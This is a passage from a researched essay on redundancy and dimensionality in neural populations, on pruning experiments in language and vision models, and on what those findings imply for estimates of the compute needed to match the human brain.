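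The number of linear dimensions can be much larger than the number of variables encoded. Suppose 36 cells each fire for a different 5-degree range of orientation. As a grating turns through 180 degrees, the cells fire one after another, and the participation ratio is 35, although only one variable is changing. Likewise, the thousand linear dimensions in mouse V1 do not imply that V1 encodes a thousand variables. Perich concludes that reports of high and low dimensionality probably do not conflict. Early experiments used simple tasks, later ones sampled more of what the brain does, and neither kind of count describes the computation by itself.

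His warning about careless comparisons is well supported by Amin's three exponents and by Pospisil and Pillow's two measures, which moved in opposite directions. The best reply is that linear dimensionality affects what a simple decoder can do. With the earlier pair of cells, one for red objects and one for round ones, a decoder that adds weighted responses and compares the sum with a threshold can separate the red objects from the blue ones, or the balls from the cubes. No choice of weights lets it detect only the red cube and the blue ball, the two objects that are red or round but not both.

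If we add a third cell that fires only for the red ball, the same kind of decoder succeeds. With weights of 1, 1 and −2, the sum is 1 for the red cube and the blue ball and 0 for the other two objects. The stimuli still vary in only two ways, so the third cell is redundant by a count of variables, but it adds a linear dimension to the population's activity and lets the decoder perform a new computation. Mazzucato and colleagues describe dimensionality as an important determinant of the tasks that neural activity can support. Dimensionality is therefore relevant to computational capacity, but it isn't a measure of it, because the number of dimensions doesn't show which decoders exist or whether the brain uses them.

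Variance is also a poor guide to function. The participation ratio gives most weight to the largest fluctuations, which may have nothing to do with the task, and a weak signal that an animal depends on may hardly change it. Much of the information about a stimulus can lie in the small fluctuations, as it did in Kafashan and colleagues' V1 recordings.

Many of the large fluctuations come from the animal's movements and arousal. Amin analysed electrode recordings from the visual cortex of 32 mice. One of the three largest patterns of fluctuation followed running speed in 29 of them, and one followed pupil size in 25 of the 26 mice with eye tracking. In his imaging data, average responses to different directions of motion occupied only 4 to 6 dimensions, while the fluctuations around those averages occupied 73 to 173. Counting all the activity in these recordings would therefore overestimate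 the dimensionality of vision by a factor of more than ten. The movement-related activity might still help the mouse, for example to distinguish its own motion from motion in the scene.

### Predicting one neuron from a few others

It is surprising that a few neurons can predict another so well if cortical activity has so many dimensions. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, treated each recorded neuron as active or silent in each time window, then predicted its state from a weighted sum of other neurons' states. An algorithm added the most useful predictor at each step. To avoid fitting chance coincidences, it stopped once the model reproduced how often the neuron was active together with each of the others.

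Among 1,485 neurons in a mouse's hippocampus, the best single predictor neuron accounted for 17 per cent of the median neuron's variability, and 15 predictors accounted for half. In a recording of 11,445 neurons in mouse visual cortex, 108 predictors, less than 1 per cent of the population, accounted for 91 per cent. Randomly chosen predictors explained almost nothing until the model included nearly all the neurons.

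Each neuron has its own set of predictors, so these results do not mean that 108 neurons could stand in for the other 11,337. A population can have many dimensions even when a few neurons accurately predict each cell. Suppose 10,000 neurons consist of 5,000 unrelated pairs, and the two cells in each pair always do the same thing. Any neuron is then perfectly predictable from its partner, yet the population has 5,000 dimensions, and removing more than half of the cells would lose information.

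The method has other limits. Treating each cell as either active or silent discards differences in how strongly it responds, and the time windows in visual cortex were two thirds of a second long, so the timing of activity within them is lost. Light leaking between neighbouring cells could make some neurons look more alike than they are. Prediction also differs from causation, as Lynn acknowledges. Two cells may be active together only because a third, unrecorded cell drives both.

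Lynn also tested how well the fitted models predict a cell's activity when some of the neurons used as predictors are removed. Nearly 90 per cent of the predictors could be removed before the information they provided about the cell fell sharply. This is strong evidence that the predictors overlap, but Lynn removed them only from the equations, using activity recorded with every neuron present. Losing 90 per cent of the cells in a living cortex would also change the activity of the rest.

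## Redundancy in artificial neural networks

Artificial units can be redundant too, so an artificial network might still need as many units as a brain area has neurons, even if the area had ten times as many neurons as its tasks need. An estimate of redundancy among neurons is therefore of little use for comparing brains with artificial networks until someone tests artificial units in the same way. In most artificial networks, a unit multiplies each of its inputs by an adjustable number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. Experimenters can measure every unit's output exactly, delete any of the units (called pruning) and retrain the rest.

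### Removing weights

Most pruning experiments delete individual weights, which correspond to synapses more than to neurons. Experiments on language models usually measure perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. A perplexity of 6 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next token (a word or part of one) as if it were choosing among six equally likely ones.

*AutoAssumption* (2026) compares pruning methods on LLaMA-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights and a perplexity of 5.68. Deleting the smallest 10 per cent of the weights raised perplexity only to 5.81, but deleting 40 per cent raised it to 8.59. When weights were chosen by the activity of their inputs as well as by their size, deleting 40 per cent raised perplexity only to 6.21. Deleting half the weights by this second method lowered the model's average accuracy on seven tasks from 60.4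 to 56.1 per cent.

Beyond that point, the damage depends mainly on whether the remaining weights can adjust. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) gives perplexities for OPT-125M, a much smaller model.

| Weights removed | Removed in one pass | Removed gradually, with the rest adapting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| 50% | 37.0 | 30.8 |
| 70% | 234 | 42.9 |
| 90% | 6,987 | 79.8 |

Larger models behave similarly. In *ROSE* (2026), an improved one-pass method still left LLaMA3-8B with a perplexity of 172 after removing 80 per cent of its weights. In *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), removing 95 per cent of LLaMA-2-7B's weights in one pass gave a perplexity of 5,619, while removing them gradually and retraining on 524 million tokens gave 13.5. The gradually pruned model works, though much less well than the intact LLaMA-7B. As with the silenced cell whose decoder had to refit its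 weights, the number of parts a network needs depends greatly on whether the rest can readjust.

### Removing units and layers

Deleting whole units is closer to deleting neurons. In *Deterministic Differentiable Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attached an adjustable multiplier to every hidden unit and every attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text. They trained only the multipliers, penalized those that stayed above zero, and deleted the units and heads whose multipliers reached zero. The table shows average accuracy on nine tasks for four sizes of the language model Qwen3.

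| Weights in the intact model | Intact | 20% of units and heads removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 65.4% | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| 8 billion | 68.0% | 65.9% | 51.8% |
| 14 billion | 71.6% | 70.7% | 58.5% |
| 32 billion | 72.1% | 71.1% | 66.5% |

Random guessing would score about 36 per cent. Deleting half the units and heads removed 60 per cent of the smallest model's performance above that level and about 15 per cent of the largest model's. These are average losses, and the largest model lost more on mathematics questions, where its score fell from 58.3 to 37.8 per cent.

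The table also shows that the drop in a model's score after pruning is a poor measure of how many units a task requires. The 8-billion-weight model scored 51.8 per cent with half its units and heads removed, while the intact 4-billion-weight model scored 65.4 per cent.

Some networks work almost as well with whole layers removed. In current language and vision models, each layer adds its output to a running total, and some layers hardly change it. Viespoli and Nanni (2026), in *Retraining-Free Depth Pruning of Vision Transformers*, looked for such layers by comparing each layer's input with its output. They could remove 20 per cent of the 40 blocks (pairs of layers) in the vision model DINOv2 without retraining, and its accuracy fell by less than 1 per cent in relative terms. The share they could remove varied between architectures.

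*The Structural Scalpel* (2025) reports that the language model LLaMA3-70B kept 91 per cent of its performance after losing 30 per cent of its layers. By contrast, a model with about 1.6 billion weights in *Scalpel and Brush* (2026) could lose one layer but not two and still meet a strict standard for output quality.

Multiple-choice tests understate the damage done by removing layers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed a quarter of the layers from several language models and retrained them on answers that the intact models had written. A Llama model with 8 billion weights recovered about 90 per cent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63 per cent on tasks that required a written answer, such as mathematics and programming. Retraining all its weights on school mathematics problems raised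 its score on such problems from 0.9 to 51.5 per cent, still below the intact model's 79.3 per cent.

Removing a single layer near the middle of the Llama model sharply reduced its accuracy on sums like (7 + 5) − 6, even though the test scored only the first token of the answer. The loss was therefore not just a failure to write long answers.

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) suggests milder damage in reasoning models that have lost 50 to 60 per cent of their weights. On problems that the intact models had solved, the pruned models failed mostly by never finishing, and their finished answers were usually right. However, when a 7-billion-weight model was given four times as much room to answer harder problems, the share of unfinished answers fell from 42.5 to 12.5 per cent but accuracy hardly changed, so most of the newly finished answers must have been wrong.

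### Pruning a large network or training a small one

A network may need some units to learn a task even if it works without them after training. Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* made this distinction prominent in 2019. They pruned small image classifiers after training, reset the remaining weights to their original random values and trained the networks again. The reduced networks, often less than a fifth of the original size, learned as well as the full ones, but they learned worse when the weights were given new random values. The method still required training the full network first to find which weights to keep.

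In *Small LLMs*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in language models. They trained a network of 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens, removed half of it and retrained the remainder on 50 billion more. They also trained networks of the same reduced shape from random weights, on either 50 billion tokens or the full 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy on eight tasks.

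| What they removed | Pruned from the large network | Small from the start, 50 billion tokens | Small from the start, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Units throughout the network | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Individual weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

When the total amount of training data was equal, the smaller networks did slightly better than those pruned by removing layers or units. They also needed less computation, because a smaller network takes less to process each token. Judging by the number of weights, pruning used about 1.6 times as much. The extra layers and units were therefore not essential for learning to perform at this level. Networks pruned by removing individual weights kept an advantage of about one percentage point, which Xu and colleagues attribute to knowledge in the surviving weights that further training did not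 reproduce. With equal retraining data, the benefit of starting from a large network shrank as more of it was removed, and nearly vanished at 81 per cent.

Extra units can still make learning easier. Training changes weights in small steps from a random start, so a unit that starts in the wrong place may never become useful. Suppose a task needs one particular detector, and training can produce it only from a unit whose four main weights start with the right signs. A single unit has a 1 in 16 chance of starting that way. With 50 units, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96 per cent, and the other 49 can be removed after training.

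Near-copies can also help by averaging out random variation from training. *Redundancy as a Structural Information Principle for Learning and Generalization* (Bi, Zhu and Calhoun, 2025) describes earlier work by Doimo and colleagues, who found that wide networks form groups of almost identical units that differ by small perturbations. If the perturbations are independent, the group's average is more accurate than any one member. Bi and colleagues argue more generally that networks handle new data best at a moderate level of redundancy. Their experiments support this in one kind of image model, so the general claim remains mostly theoretical.

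### What a random subset of units retains

In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) kept units at random, whereas pruning methods choose what to delete. They trained a new linear decoder on a random subset of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. With 20 per cent of the units, accuracy on a set of images in ten categories was within 5 per cent of the full layer's accuracy. Different random subsets performed almost equally well, so the redundancy was spread through the layer.

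The result depended strongly on the task. Nanda and colleagues could drop 90 per cent of the units while keeping 90 per cent of the full layer's accuracy on the ten categories, but only 20 per cent of the units on 102 kinds of flower. The result also depended on the layer's width, as a version trained with only 8 units in the layer needed nearly all of them. The errors from dropping units fell mainly on a few categories, which an average score would not show.

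Later work on text embeddings, the lists of numbers that models produce to represent passages, also found that redundancy depends on the task. According to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), two models could sort texts into categories almost as well with 8 numbers, 0.2 per cent of the original list, as with the full list. A third model lost about 13 points when it kept 12.5 per cent. Searching for a matching passage requires finer distinctions than sorting. For one of the first two models, *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) reports that sorting barely changed down to 256 numbers, while search was already worse at 1,024.

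*Your CLIP has 164 dimensions of noise* (2026) reports that removing random directions from the embeddings of image-and-text models generally reduced accuracy, although it also identifies an equal number of directions that can be removed without reducing accuracy.

All these experiments refit a decoder or compare embeddings, so they don't test whether the original network would still work with the reduced layer. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a test inside a running model, on six units involved in choosing a word that begins with a vowel after "an". The experiment disabled every combination of the six, along with most other units in the same layers. Even the strongest unit could be replaced by fewer than all five of the others. Some other groups of units were more redundant than this one, and some were less.

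### How many dimensions artificial activity has

Measured dimensionality varies as widely in artificial networks as in the cortex, often for similar reasons. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) counts 57 to 59 dimensions above a chosen threshold in Llama layers that have 4,096. But the measurement used only 200 prompts, and *Intention Collapse* (2026) points out that the number of samples limits such counts in language models too. The result is therefore weak evidence that the other 4,000 or so dimensions are unused.

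A few extreme units can also dominate the count of dimensions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds that in some models one or two directions hold 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers, because a few units reach very large values, around 8,000 in one model. Models without such units, including Llama-3-8B, need hundreds of directions.

*Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) reports a higher figure of roughly 1,000 effective dimensions in the middle layers of a model with 2 billion weights. It applies the participation ratio to the total activity of each unit instead of to the covariance eigenvalues. This measures how evenly the network uses its units, so 1,000 copies of one unit would also score 1,000.

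### Storing more features than units

The unit count can also underestimate how many features a network represents. In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has units.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case, in which one unit represents two features. The unit is 1 when only feature A is present, −1 when only B is present, and 0 when neither is. A decoder that treats positive values as A and negative values as B fails only when both are present, because they cancel out. If each feature independently occurs in 1 per cent of inputs, that happens once in 10,000 inputs. No linear decoder, however, can recover more than half the variance of either feature. Counting linear dimensions would also give only one, although the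 unit carries two variables.

Larger networks can represent far more features than they have units, provided few features are present at once. If at most k of d features are active, a suitable nonlinear decoder needs on the order of k log(d/k) units. For ten active features out of a million, that is about a hundred units, multiplied by a constant. Computing new features takes more units than storing them. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Adler and Shavit that, for certain families of yes-or-no functions, m units can compute at most on the order of m²/log m features, which still allows more features than units.

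It is unclear how far real networks exploit this. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) predicts that a model's error falls in inverse proportion to its width when superposition is strong, and *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) cites experiments on language models that support this relation. The evidence is indirect. Nobody has a complete list of a trained network's features, and Shi and colleagues warn that methods for finding features can score well on several tests even when the directions they find have barely moved from random starting points.

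A layer can have both superposition and diffused redundancy. Suppose it stores each feature along a random direction, and 11 features of equal strength are active. A simple readout of one feature picks up interference from the other ten, with a variance of about 10/m for m units. With 2,000 units, the standard deviation of the interference is 0.07 of the feature's strength. Keeping a random 400 units raises it to 0.16, which is still low enough to tell whether the feature is present. With 40 units it is 0.5, and a decoder with its threshold halfway would wrongly report an absent feature as present about one time in six. Dropping most of the units can therefore leave performance on a coarse task almost unchanged, even if the layer stores far more features than it has units.

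### Units without noise

An ordinary artificial unit gives the same output whenever the network receives the same input, apart from tiny rounding differences. Such units therefore have no noise correlations, and shuffling repeated trials would change nothing. The noise variance in the formula for linear Fisher information would be zero, so a single unit whose output changes with the stimulus would have unlimited information about small changes in the stimulus.

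Copies are much less useful in a trained artificial network than in a brain because the network's units have no noise to average away. A hundred identical units can do nothing that one unit with larger outgoing weights can't. One artificial unit could therefore replace a hundred neurons with the same tuning, whether the neurons' noise was independent or shared, although it could not remove noise already in the input.

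Noise also limits how much information a single unit can carry. Suppose a neuron fires between 0 and 40 spikes, and noise makes counts less than 8 apart indistinguishable. It then has about 6 usable levels, or 2.6 bits, while an artificial unit with 1,000 distinguishable levels has about 10 bits. Superposition should therefore be harder in noisy neurons, because noise adds to the decoding errors caused by interference between features.

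Artificial networks may still need redundancy to resist altered inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered slightly to cause mistakes, greatly increased diffused redundancy. Dropout made almost no difference, although it switches off random units during training and might be expected to spread information across them. The first result suggests that robust networks use units that carry overlapping information, but adversarial training also changes much else in a network, so the overlap may not be what makes it robust.

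## From neuron count to the needs of an artificial system

Estimates of the computing power that would match a human brain usually start by counting neurons or synapses. If many neurons duplicate each other's information, and artificial units have no noise to average away, an artificial system should need fewer parts than the brain has. In steps, the argument is:

1. Estimates of the brain's computing power multiply the number of neurons or synapses by a cost for each one.
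2. Many neurons duplicate information that other neurons carry.
3. A system without noise does not need the duplicates.
4. Therefore, dividing an estimate by the amount of duplication gives the computing power that an artificial system needs.

The conclusion follows from these premises only if the neurons are duplicates for everything the brain uses them for, not just for the variable in one experiment, and if the computation required falls in proportion to the number of neurons.

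### What the estimates count

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Carlsmith (2020) estimates that the brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. Together, they receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. If each spike takes 1 to 100 floating-point operations to imitate, the total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). The low figure covers a single addition or multiplication per spike, and the high one covers a more detailed electrical response with some margin.

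He separately estimates the computation needed to determine whether each neuron fires. With about 10¹¹ neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each, this also comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His estimate for learning has the same upper limit, and he leaves the overall range unchanged because the figures are so rough. Taking other methods into account, he thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required.

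Carlsmith considers these budgets large enough, not minimums. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge. If it has 100,000, that many are enough for such a bridge, but a better design might use far fewer. A redundancy discount is an attempt to estimate how many bricks could be removed from the old bridge.

Carlsmith discusses that possibility only briefly. Many neuroscience models average over groups of neurons or treat them as redundant representations of one variable, and he says this suggests "possibly much smaller" compute budgets. With more time, he would have investigated this first. He finds it plausible that less than 10¹³ FLOP/s is enough for a model that does not represent individual neurons, but he does not derive that figure from measurements of redundancy.

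He also gives probabilities for a model that has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse.

| Computing power that such a model needs | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Below 10¹³ FLOP/s | about 15% |
| 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ | about 30% |
| 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ | about 30% |
| 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ | about 20% |
| Above 10²¹ | about 5% |

By definition, this model cannot summarize groups of neurons, so its estimates do not include any reduction from redundancy. A fivefold reduction would be small compared with the uncertainty in the table, but a thousandfold reduction would matter a great deal.

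Some estimates don't add up computation neuron by neuron. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that about 10⁹ calculations per second would do the work of the retina. Carlsmith scales this up to the whole brain, using the retina's share of the brain's mass, neurons, synapses and energy use, and gets 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. If the retina and the rest of the brain are equally redundant, dividing this result by ten to account for redundancy would correct for it twice, because Moravec's figure already leaves out the retina's duplicate cells and equal redundancy doesn't change the ratio between the retina and the brain.

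### Duplicates for one variable or for all

The neuroscientist Markus Meister makes perhaps the clearest expert case for discounting the neuron count in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019). He says that synapses are noisy, unlike silicon, and that the brain uses huge numbers of neurons for the same variable, probably because one neuron can't represent it reliably. He expects human-level artificial systems to use methods better suited to silicon, and therefore to need less computing power than estimates scaled up from the retina suggest. He adds that even a working model of the retina could probably have fewer model neurons than the retina has cells, because the cells' activity is so regular.

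Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* (2020) likewise reports that much of neuroscience treats neural populations as redundant representations of a few important variables. Carlsmith cites Wärnberg and Kumar's estimate that about 10 variables describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. That figure is a poor guide to the cortex in general. Activity in mouse visual cortex had about a thousand dimensions when the mice viewed thousands of images, and the number of dimensions was still rising in the million-neuron recording.

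Neuroscientist Konrad Kording disputes the idea that a brain area has one simple job. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019), he points out that the primary visual cortex also carries signals about movement and expectations. In the primary motor cortex, rewards explain more of the variation in activity than movement does. Two cells that look like duplicates when an experimenter varies only orientation may therefore carry different information about other variables.

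Kording's evidence also gives some support to the opposite view, that many neurons are redundant. He says that researchers who look for a signal that matters to animals find it everywhere in the brain, which means the signal has many copies. The number of spare neurons depends on how many different variables the neurons carry, and experiments on one variable cannot measure how many there are.

### The same curve with different safe cuts

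Extending the earlier jitter example shows how much the number of variables matters. In the original example, each neuron alone provided 0.01 per square degree of information about direction, the cap was 1 per square degree, and 1,900 neurons reached 95 per cent of that cap.

The example can be extended to 10,000 such neurons that each respond to K independent variables at once. For each variable, a neuron's slope has the same size as before and a random sign. Each variable has its own jitter, which occurs only when that variable is present in the stimulus and is scaled so that the earlier numbers still apply.

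When all the variables are present, a linear decoder has to estimate each one correctly whatever the values of the others. Keeping K variables apart uses up about K neurons' worth of information, so a group of N neurons provides roughly

I = 0.01(N − K) / [1 + 0.01(N − K)]

about each variable, provided N is larger than K.

| Neurons kept | Direction alone | Each of 100 variables | Each of 5,000 variables |
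|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 6,900 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 5,100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 1,900 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Impossible to separate |

With 100 variables, an engineer could discard 81 per cent of the neurons and keep about 95 per cent of the maximum information about every variable. With 5,000 variables, the full population works almost as well as before, but the same cut fails because the decoder would have to find 5,000 unknowns from 1,900 numbers, which no set of weights can do. Keeping 95 per cent of the maximum now takes about 6,900 neurons, so the engineer could discard only 31 per cent.

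An experimenter who presents only direction would measure the values in the direction column for both populations, so both curves would have the same bend and reach 95 per cent at 1,900 neurons. The experimenter could not tell from these curves that only one population can lose most of its cells.

Measuring dimensionality while all the variables change would distinguish the two populations. If the variables change equally and we leave out the noise, the participation ratio is about NK/(N + K), or 99 for the population with 100 variables and 3,333 for the one with 5,000. The experiment would have to be long, because by Amin's formula for limited data, 1,000 independent samples would give a participation ratio of only about 770 instead of 3,333.

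The example may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that all 5,000 variables are present at once. In a real scene, most of the things an animal can recognize are absent. If only 20 of the 5,000 variables are present at a time, superposition allows a nonlinear decoder to recover them from some constant multiple of about 110 units, so 1,900 might be plenty. But the decoder would have to find out which variables are present before estimating them, so some of the reduction in units would be offset by extra computation.

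### What noise-free units can replace

So far the engineer has only discarded noisy neurons. Replacing them with units that add no noise of their own allows a larger reduction. A single such unit still inherits the jitter in direction but reaches the cap, so it could replace all 10,000 neurons if direction were the only variable. A linear system needs one unit per variable, so the reduction falls from 10,000-fold for one variable to a hundredfold for 100 variables and twofold for 5,000.

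There is some practical evidence that noisy systems need more parts. Chris Eliasmith builds large brain simulations, including SPAUN, which has about 6.5 million model neurons and performs perception, pattern recognition and movement tasks. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Chris Eliasmith, September 25, 2019* (2019), he says that nearly everything in his models also works when he makes it random, but that the random versions need more synapses, so he runs them without randomness.

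The argument also assumes that an artificial unit can do whatever a neuron does apart from its noise. Eliasmith's models of attention give a reason to doubt this. They needed more neurons than seems biologically realistic, and he thinks the number would fall sharply if the model neurons could perform nonlinear steps in their dendrites, the branches that receive most of a cell's input. A simple artificial unit may therefore do less than one neuron, so an engineer might have to add units even after removing every duplicate.

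Experts disagree about the size of this correction. Eliasmith thinks adding simple nonlinear dendrites might double the computation needed to model a neuron. Meister gives a similar factor for a cortical cell with separate models for its main body and its upper dendrites. Kording told Open Philanthropy that one neuron might be equivalent to a three-layer network with its own internal training. That would multiply the computation by about 100,000, raising an estimate of 10¹⁵ multiplications per second to 10²⁰, and would more than offset even a thousandfold reduction from redundancy.

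Meister prefers compact models because nothing yet requires neuroscientists to use larger ones. This is a sensible rule for research, and compact models predict about 80 per cent of the variance in the retina's responses to natural scenes. But neuroscientists know what the retina is for, while in the middle of the brain, as Meister says, they often don't know which aspects of a cell's activity matter. Compact models may look adequate there only because nobody knows what they fail to reproduce.

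Neurons also overlap for reasons other than noise. Some respond to combinations of features, like the earlier cell for red balls, and let a simple decoder make new distinctions. A noise-free system without them would have to compute those combinations somewhere else.

### Six discounts for one estimate

Even if duplicates can be removed, estimating the compute saved requires a number to divide by. The table divides a starting estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s by six candidate factors from earlier sections, assuming that the compute required falls in proportion to the number of units.

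| Measure | Amount needed | Total | Reduction | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units and attention heads that a large language model needs to stay within about 1 point of its original test score | 80% | 100% | 1.25-fold | 8 × 10¹⁴ |
| Mouse V1 neurons that carry 95% of the information about direction | 48,000 | 283,000–655,500 | 6- to 14-fold | 7 × 10¹³ to 1.7 × 10¹⁴ |
| Linear dimensions in mouse V1 responses to thousands of images | About 1,000 | 10,000 | 10-fold | 10¹⁴ |
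| Participation ratio of those responses | About 97 | 10,000 | 100-fold | 10¹³ |
| Reliable V1 neurons that match a mouse's judgement of orientation | 75 | 1 million | 13,000-fold | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Participation ratio of monkey motor cortex during reaching | At most 10.5 | 500 million | 48 million-fold | 2 × 10⁷ |

The results differ by a factor of about 40 million. The lowest is clearly too low for a whole brain, since it is a fiftieth of Moravec's estimate for the retina alone. It mostly reflects how simple the monkey's task was, and the figure of 75 neurons likewise applies to a single judgement.

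The two dimension counts come from the same recordings but differ tenfold because the participation ratio gives little weight to small fluctuations. Neither count measures precision, and both would change with the number of images and neurons.

The 6- to 14-fold figure accounts only for direction. If we count only the neurons that respond to the grating's part of the visual field, the figure falls to between 1- and 10-fold, so there might be no saving.

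Pruning comes closest to testing how much a whole system can lose. But the 1.25-fold reduction measures the spare capacity of only one trained, noise-free network, and a cortex could have more or less. An artificial network that matched a brain would probably have spare units too, so removing every duplicate from the brain's neuron count could leave fewer units than engineers would need to train such a network.

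Multiplying the discounts of 14 and 100 together would also be wrong, because it would count some of the overlap between neurons twice. The overlap that makes 48,000 neurons nearly sufficient for direction is partly the same overlap that lowers the participation ratio.

### Fewer neurons and fewer operations

The cerebellum, at the back of the human brain, contains about 69 billion neurons, or 80 per cent of the brain's total. This makes it a good test of whether an artificial system's needs fall in proportion to the number of neurons left out. A very small number of people have no cerebellum, and some reports describe only mild effects on their intelligence, though others describe severe impairment. Leaving out the cerebellum might therefore seem to cut the estimate of those needs fivefold.

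Carlsmith doubts this. The cerebellum makes up about 10 per cent of the brain's mass and uses less than 10 per cent of its energy. If energy use roughly tracks synaptic activity, removing the cerebellum, with four fifths of the brain's neurons, would reduce a synapse-based estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s only to about 9 × 10¹⁴. He also expects some tasks, perhaps neurosurgery or calligraphy, to depend heavily on the cerebellum, so a system that had to match everything a brain can do could not leave it out.

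He makes the same reply about larger losses. Pulsifer and colleagues followed 71 patients who had lost the use of one cerebral hemisphere through surgery for severe seizures. Between surgery and follow-up, IQ changed by less than 15 points in 34 of the 53 patients with scores. These patients were seriously ill before the operation, so the result doesn't show that a healthy brain could do without one half. Even if it did, the requirement would fall only about twofold, which is small compared with Carlsmith's range.

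Within a single network, by contrast, the computation required can fall faster than the number of neurons. Eliasmith told Open Philanthropy that in his simulations, handling input at the synapses takes a thousand to ten thousand times as much computation as updating the cell bodies. The total therefore depends much more on the number of connections than on the number of cells.

Suppose each of 10,000 neurons receives input from a random tenth of the population, which makes 10 million connections. If we keep a random 19 per cent of the neurons, each of the remaining 1,900 receives input from about 190 others, which leaves about 361,000 connections. Reducing the number of neurons about fivefold therefore reduces the number of connections about 28-fold, to 3.6 per cent of the original.

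The larger saving may not last, because each surviving neuron has lost four fifths of its input and may no longer function properly. Restoring each to 1,000 inputs would raise the total to 1.9 million connections, or 19 per cent of the original number. Connections from other brain areas also fall only to 19 per cent, because the cut removes none of the cells that send them.

Firing rates matter too, because Carlsmith's method assigns compute to each spike that reaches a synapse. Removing a neuron that hardly ever fires therefore saves almost no compute. If the 81 per cent of neurons that an engineer discards produce only half of the spikes, and every neuron has the same number of outgoing connections, the compute required falls by half. It may fall by less if the remaining neurons have to fire more to compensate.

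### A lower estimate and the replies to it

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, starts from Carlsmith's method and arrives at a lower figure. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means a system as good at inventing science as the mathematician John von Neumann. He argues for 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spikes through synapses per second and counts one operation for each. He calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming graphics card of early 2023, at about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, could run such a system.

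He considers the bound conservative because he would reduce it by a further factor of perhaps 100, though he doesn't justify this number. The factor represents the savings from running the brain's algorithms directly on a chip instead of simulating the neurons that run them. Similarly, a laptop can multiply two numbers directly much faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them.

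This saving differs from redundancy. Carlsmith's example is the V100, a computer chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't know how the chip worked might assume one operation per transistor per tick, or 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, but the chip performs only about 10¹⁴. The estimate is 200,000 times too high even if no two transistors do the same job. The two savings can overlap, though. An engineer who rewrites the brain's algorithm efficiently would also leave out duplicate neurons, so dividing by 100 and then by a redundancy factor could count part of the saving twice.

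Other researchers argued in reply for much more computing power. David Dalrymple proposed about 1,000 operations per second for each synapse, which comes to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for 10¹⁴ synapses. One commenter reached the same total by considering graphics cards, which reach full speed only on dense matrices, where almost every entry matters. Most possible connections between neurons don't exist, so the 10¹⁴ synapses would occupy a matrix with at least 10¹⁵ entries, mostly zeros. Processing that matrix 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's probabilities assume hardware that can skip the zeros.

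This objection is strong against running a copy of the brain's wiring on a graphics card, but weaker against Byrnes's main claim, since he doesn't propose to copy the wiring. He replied that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, seems to do about ten times as much thinking per operation as the language areas of the cortex. The commenter's figures make the two roughly equal. Both calculations depend on guesses about how much of the cortex handles language and how much thought one run of the model represents.

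### Memory and learning

FLOP/s measures only how fast a system computes. Marblestone suggests that much of the brain's hardware may store and look up memories, and a conventional computer, which keeps its memory separate from its processors, may need extra operations to find and update what it has stored. Carlsmith sets this aside by assuming adequate memory and communication.

Byrnes estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of learned information. He raised the limit to about 100 gigabytes in 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books. The higher limit is about 0.01 bits per synapse if the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses. Another commenter assumed one byte per synapse and 68 billion neurons with 1,000 synapses each, which gives 68 terabytes, almost 700 times Byrnes's higher limit.

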